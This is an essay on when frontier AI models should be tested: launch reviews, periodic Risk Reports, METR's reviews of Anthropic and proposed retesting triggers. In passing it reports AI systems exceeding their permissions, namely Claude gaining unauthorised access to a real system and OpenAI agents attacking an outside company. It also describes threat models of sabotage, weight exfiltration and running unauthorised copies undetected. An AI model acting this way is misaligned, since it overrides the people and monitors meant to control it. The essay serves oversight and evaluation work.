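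Safeguards can also fail between launches. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). Anthropic releases a new model every couple of months, so several launch reviews probably missed the gap.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued for the third step. It warned that a model in internal use could sabotage AI research, copy its parameters to computers outside the company or recruit human supporters. Tests just before release can't catch misbehaviour that happens during training or internal use. METR pointed out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. The July incidents, in which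 OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test, make METR's argument hard to dispute.

METR has since tried out such assessments for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a podcast about this work, Wiblin (2026) describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of an evil Claude and looking for ways to get away with running unauthorised copies of the model. An exercise like this tests the company's defences along with the model.

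AISI took a milder position in its October 2026 statement on best practice. After warning that risk management was falling behind, it offered to help develop better practices, which could later inform formal standards. But it said it was not seeking to impose requirements, so developers would still decide how often to test and what to do with the results.

These arguments support testing more often, but not dropping the launch review. Models need an extra check before launch because they are used internally first, and more checks afterwards because their tools and budgets change. Anyone who wants to drop the launch review would have to show that it takes effort away from more informative tests, or that later tests would catch all the same problems in time to prevent harm.

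### How fast a test result goes out of date

AISI's estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months gives a rough measure of how quickly a result ages. If a result is t months old, the frontier has since moved by a factor of

g = 2^(t/4.7)

This is about 2.4 after six months and 5.9 after twelve. If the best model at the time of a test could handle tasks that take an expert an hour, the best model a year later could handle tasks that take an expert almost six hours. The table shows how much these figures depend on the doubling time.

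| Age of the result | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 256 |

AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. The doubling time of a month and a half is the middle of the later range for runs with 50 million tokens. The 256-fold increase isn't a serious forecast, because it extends a trend based on a few recent models for another year. But even the six-month figures differ by a factor of almost ten.

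The middle column is fairly stable. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives a six-month factor of 2.3 to 2.8. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's similar data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, about as much as six months of progress. Evaluators therefore know the speed of improvement better than the current level, although a capability threshold depends on the level.

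The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the tasks represent the ability of concern. It covers cyber security and can't be applied to biology or persuasion. A model with 2.4 times the horizon also isn't necessarily 2.4 times as dangerous. The harm might barely change, or it might jump if the model can now complete a whole attack.

It also describes a succession of new models. A model with fixed parameters doesn't improve every 4.7 months, though people may get more out of it with better tools, better prompts or more computing power. The factor of 2.4 measures how outdated a government's picture of the frontier is after six months, not how much one released model has changed. New models therefore need testing more urgently than old ones.

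Evaluators have little time for each new model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most risks would take up four of those weeks. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Harder tests also take longer to prepare. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and in five months the horizon grows by a factor of 2.1. If an evaluator starts building a range twice as hard as current models can manage, new models may be able to solve it by the time it is ready.

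### Anthropic's move from thresholds to periodic reports

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in separating risk assessment from individual launches, but it was retesting models on a schedule long before that. Its first policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in method. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from further training and better tools. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that it could grow fourfold before the next test and still have some margin left.

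This was difficult in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic reported finishing its latest round of tests three days late. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and extended the interval to six months so staff wouldn't have to rush. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and that it couldn't reliably predict the sixfold margin with its methods.

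Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in further training and elicitation. The longer interval gave testers time to do better work but also let models improve more between tests.

Under these earlier policies, companies were supposed to act on a bad result. Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

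Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

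In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that the company had given people the impression it was binding itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation about it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe the company broke its word. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

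Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is plausible, but it would justify almost any relaxation whenever a rival is close behind. The flexibility can also favour caution, as in November, when Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models although no rule required it. But without a rule, outsiders can't predict when the company will pause or what would end the pause.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover every public model, as well as models in internal use that pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones did, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In these reports, Anthropic makes a case for how large the remaining risk is and whether the benefits justify it, instead of checking whether a score crosses a line. It still discusses capability thresholds, but crossing one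 no longer automatically requires a pause.

Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest one could be seven months out of date just before the next appears, and the frontier would have moved by a factor of 2.8 in that time. To reduce this lag, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and an internal model that is better only at biology doesn't trigger an extra analysis until release.

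The August report shows what a periodic review can add. It raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The classifier gap made the company's earlier view of known biological and chemical weapons look too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also discusses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. A review of only a new model's abilities could easily miss such problems with how the company works.

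### What METR found in the reports

Anthropic has let METR review parts of its Risk Reports. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, which considers whether Anthropic's AI systems might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out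 misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities needs frequent checking, because it may stop being true as models improve. If the conclusion depended on strong safeguards, Anthropic would still have to test those safeguards, but a more capable model wouldn't automatically undermine the conclusion.

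The October review did not assess misuse, so it is not evidence for Anthropic's conclusions about biological weapons. It was also relatively lightweight. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time the review appeared, almost four months after 15 July, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later. The extra access made the review better informed, but the review came too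 late to affect the August report or the September launch.

Outsiders also cannot easily check METR's reasoning. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger, but because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the assessment.

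### Why the launch decision still matters

Holding back a model before launch is usually less disruptive than withdrawing it afterward. Before launch, customers haven't built anything on the model, so a delay mainly costs the developer revenue and keeps users waiting for the benefits. Withdrawing a model interrupts work that already depends on it. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, for example, security teams lost access along with everyone else.

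A bad test result after launch is still useful if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer has milder options than withdrawing it, such as tightening a filter, limiting a risky function to vetted users or closing accounts. But these measures can't undo harm that has already happened, and a developer may hesitate to restrict a popular product on uncertain evidence.

A refusal at launch also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. The equivalent decision at those stages is whether to give a new model tools, network access or a role in the company's research. Anthropic's August report describes a review process before internal deployment. However, Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that Anthropic's separate framework for regulators has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

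Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and developers to be legally required to take part. It argues that these models may have new and poorly understood capabilities, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Under its proposal, riskier models would face more outside scrutiny. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, which a Risk Report published months later can't provide.

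Continuous testing can't replace the launch review for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies after release. Retesting open models still shows defenders which attacks have become widely available. Testing the best closed models also gives defenders time to prepare, because open-weight models may match those models four to seven months later.

### Tests need consequences

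A test doesn't protect anyone if nobody has decided what a bad result would change. This is the main weakness of replacing thresholds with periodic reports. Anthropic's leaders can act on a worrying result, but they can also conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Fixed thresholds have their own problems. Anthropic changed several thresholds in its biological tests because they turned out to be poorly placed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for outsiders to audit companies' safety claims in the usual sense. Companies don't make standardised claims that can be cleanly verified, and it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even for the next few months. A strict rule based on a poor measurement could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

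It would help to write the safety argument as separate steps, so that a new result could count against a particular step. Anthropic's August report does this for misalignment, with eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so a test that found such capabilities would clearly weaken the case. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the report's sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons are less formal. For those risks, it is harder to tell in advance which result would change Anthropic's mind.

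Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly placing a safe model above a threshold. If a developer runs it every month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A single high score should therefore lead to temporary precautions and a more careful test, not an immediate withdrawal. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is similar. Checking a capability test result takes longer, but a developer could still choose the temporary precautions in advance.

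### Staff, time and exposed tests

Evaluators already struggle to keep up with launches. If five developers each release a model every ten weeks and each test takes two weeks, a single team testing them all would have no time left to retest old models, build harder tasks or investigate a surprising result. Incidents also take up staff time. AISI had to assign several teams to improving the security of its tests after July.

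Giving outsiders access also adds work for the developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that more frequent audits keep their findings relevant but create friction for development and safety teams. Access to technical information can help auditors do better work, but it increases the risk of leaks.

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer embed a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis. These are better terms than METR had for its October review, although Anthropic can still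 redact confidential information.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that the company chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Six people can't check everything a large developer does or stop a launch.

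They can still help uncover problems. Anthropic discovered the January 2026 incident, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real system, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident as serious. People could never have read that many transcripts. Automated searches could make continuous oversight much cheaper, although the January case shows that they can miss something important.

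Using the same tests repeatedly can also distort the results. Every run gives the developer another chance to see the tasks, and solutions may end up in training data. Astra's recall of a published flaw during ExploitBench is an example of this distortion. Staff may also adjust a model or its tools to suit a familiar test without intending to cheat.

Evaluators can limit this by replacing some tasks in every round. If AISI replaced a quarter of its 96 capture-the-flag tasks every three months, it would have a completely new set each year, but it would need to write 24 new tasks each time. It could use the tasks it kept from the previous round to compare scores over time. Replacing a whole cyber range is much harder, so evaluators should save the tests that are hardest to replace for when the result could change a decision.

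### A launch review with retesting triggers

The most practical design keeps the launch review and adds tests when something relevant changes. The marks in this table are illustrative and don't come from any published policy.

| What changes | When to retest | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Before staff or customers get a new checkpoint | Quick automated tests, with slower ones if scores rise |
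| Tools | When new software clearly improves results on a small fixed set of tasks | The tests that the software affects |
| Price | When the same money buys four times as many tokens | Long runs on the hardest tasks |
| Elapsed time | After three months without a test | A broad set that includes new tasks |

The price mark should be large enough to make a visible difference in test results. In AISI's example, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about five percentage points. Quadrupling the budget would therefore add about ten points, which is easier to distinguish from chance on a set of 70 tasks. The marks for new tools require more judgement, because a tool that helps with cyber tasks may not help with biology.

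The right time interval depends on how early the tests give a warning. Suppose the developer sets a warning line below the dangerous level by a factor of B. If horizons double every d months, new models on the trend take d × log₂(B) months to get from the warning line to the dangerous level. The developer has to fit both the wait for the next test and its response into that time:

T + L ≤ d × log₂(B)

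Here T is the interval between tests, and L is the time needed to run them, review the results and add protections. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and a warning line at 1/2.4 of the dangerous level, T + L can be at most about six months. If L is two months, the developer has to test at least every four months.

If the doubling time is only 1.5 months, the right-hand side falls to 1.9 months, so a response that takes two months would come too late however often the developer tested. To keep testing every three months, the developer would need a warning line at about a tenth of the dangerous level, which would cause many more early alarms. Anthropic followed the same logic when it originally combined a fourfold testing interval with a sixfold margin, but it found that it couldn't predict the margin reliably.

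A design like this also makes the launch decision easier. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench bad policies, but waiting can leave society exposed. If everyone knows when the next test is due and what happens if the result is bad, a developer can approve a hosted model provisionally, and a regulator doesn't have to settle every question at launch. Provisional approval isn't possible for an open-weight model, so its developer has to test as much as possible before release, including tests with larger budgets and further training.

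The developer would still control several of the triggers, because it knows when a checkpoint has changed and usually decides whether the change is large enough to matter. That judgement is getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming more difficult to measure. If a saturated test can no longer detect an improvement, a rule that requires new tests only after a significant improvement may never take effect. A three-month deadline avoids this problem because people outside the company can tell when it has passed.
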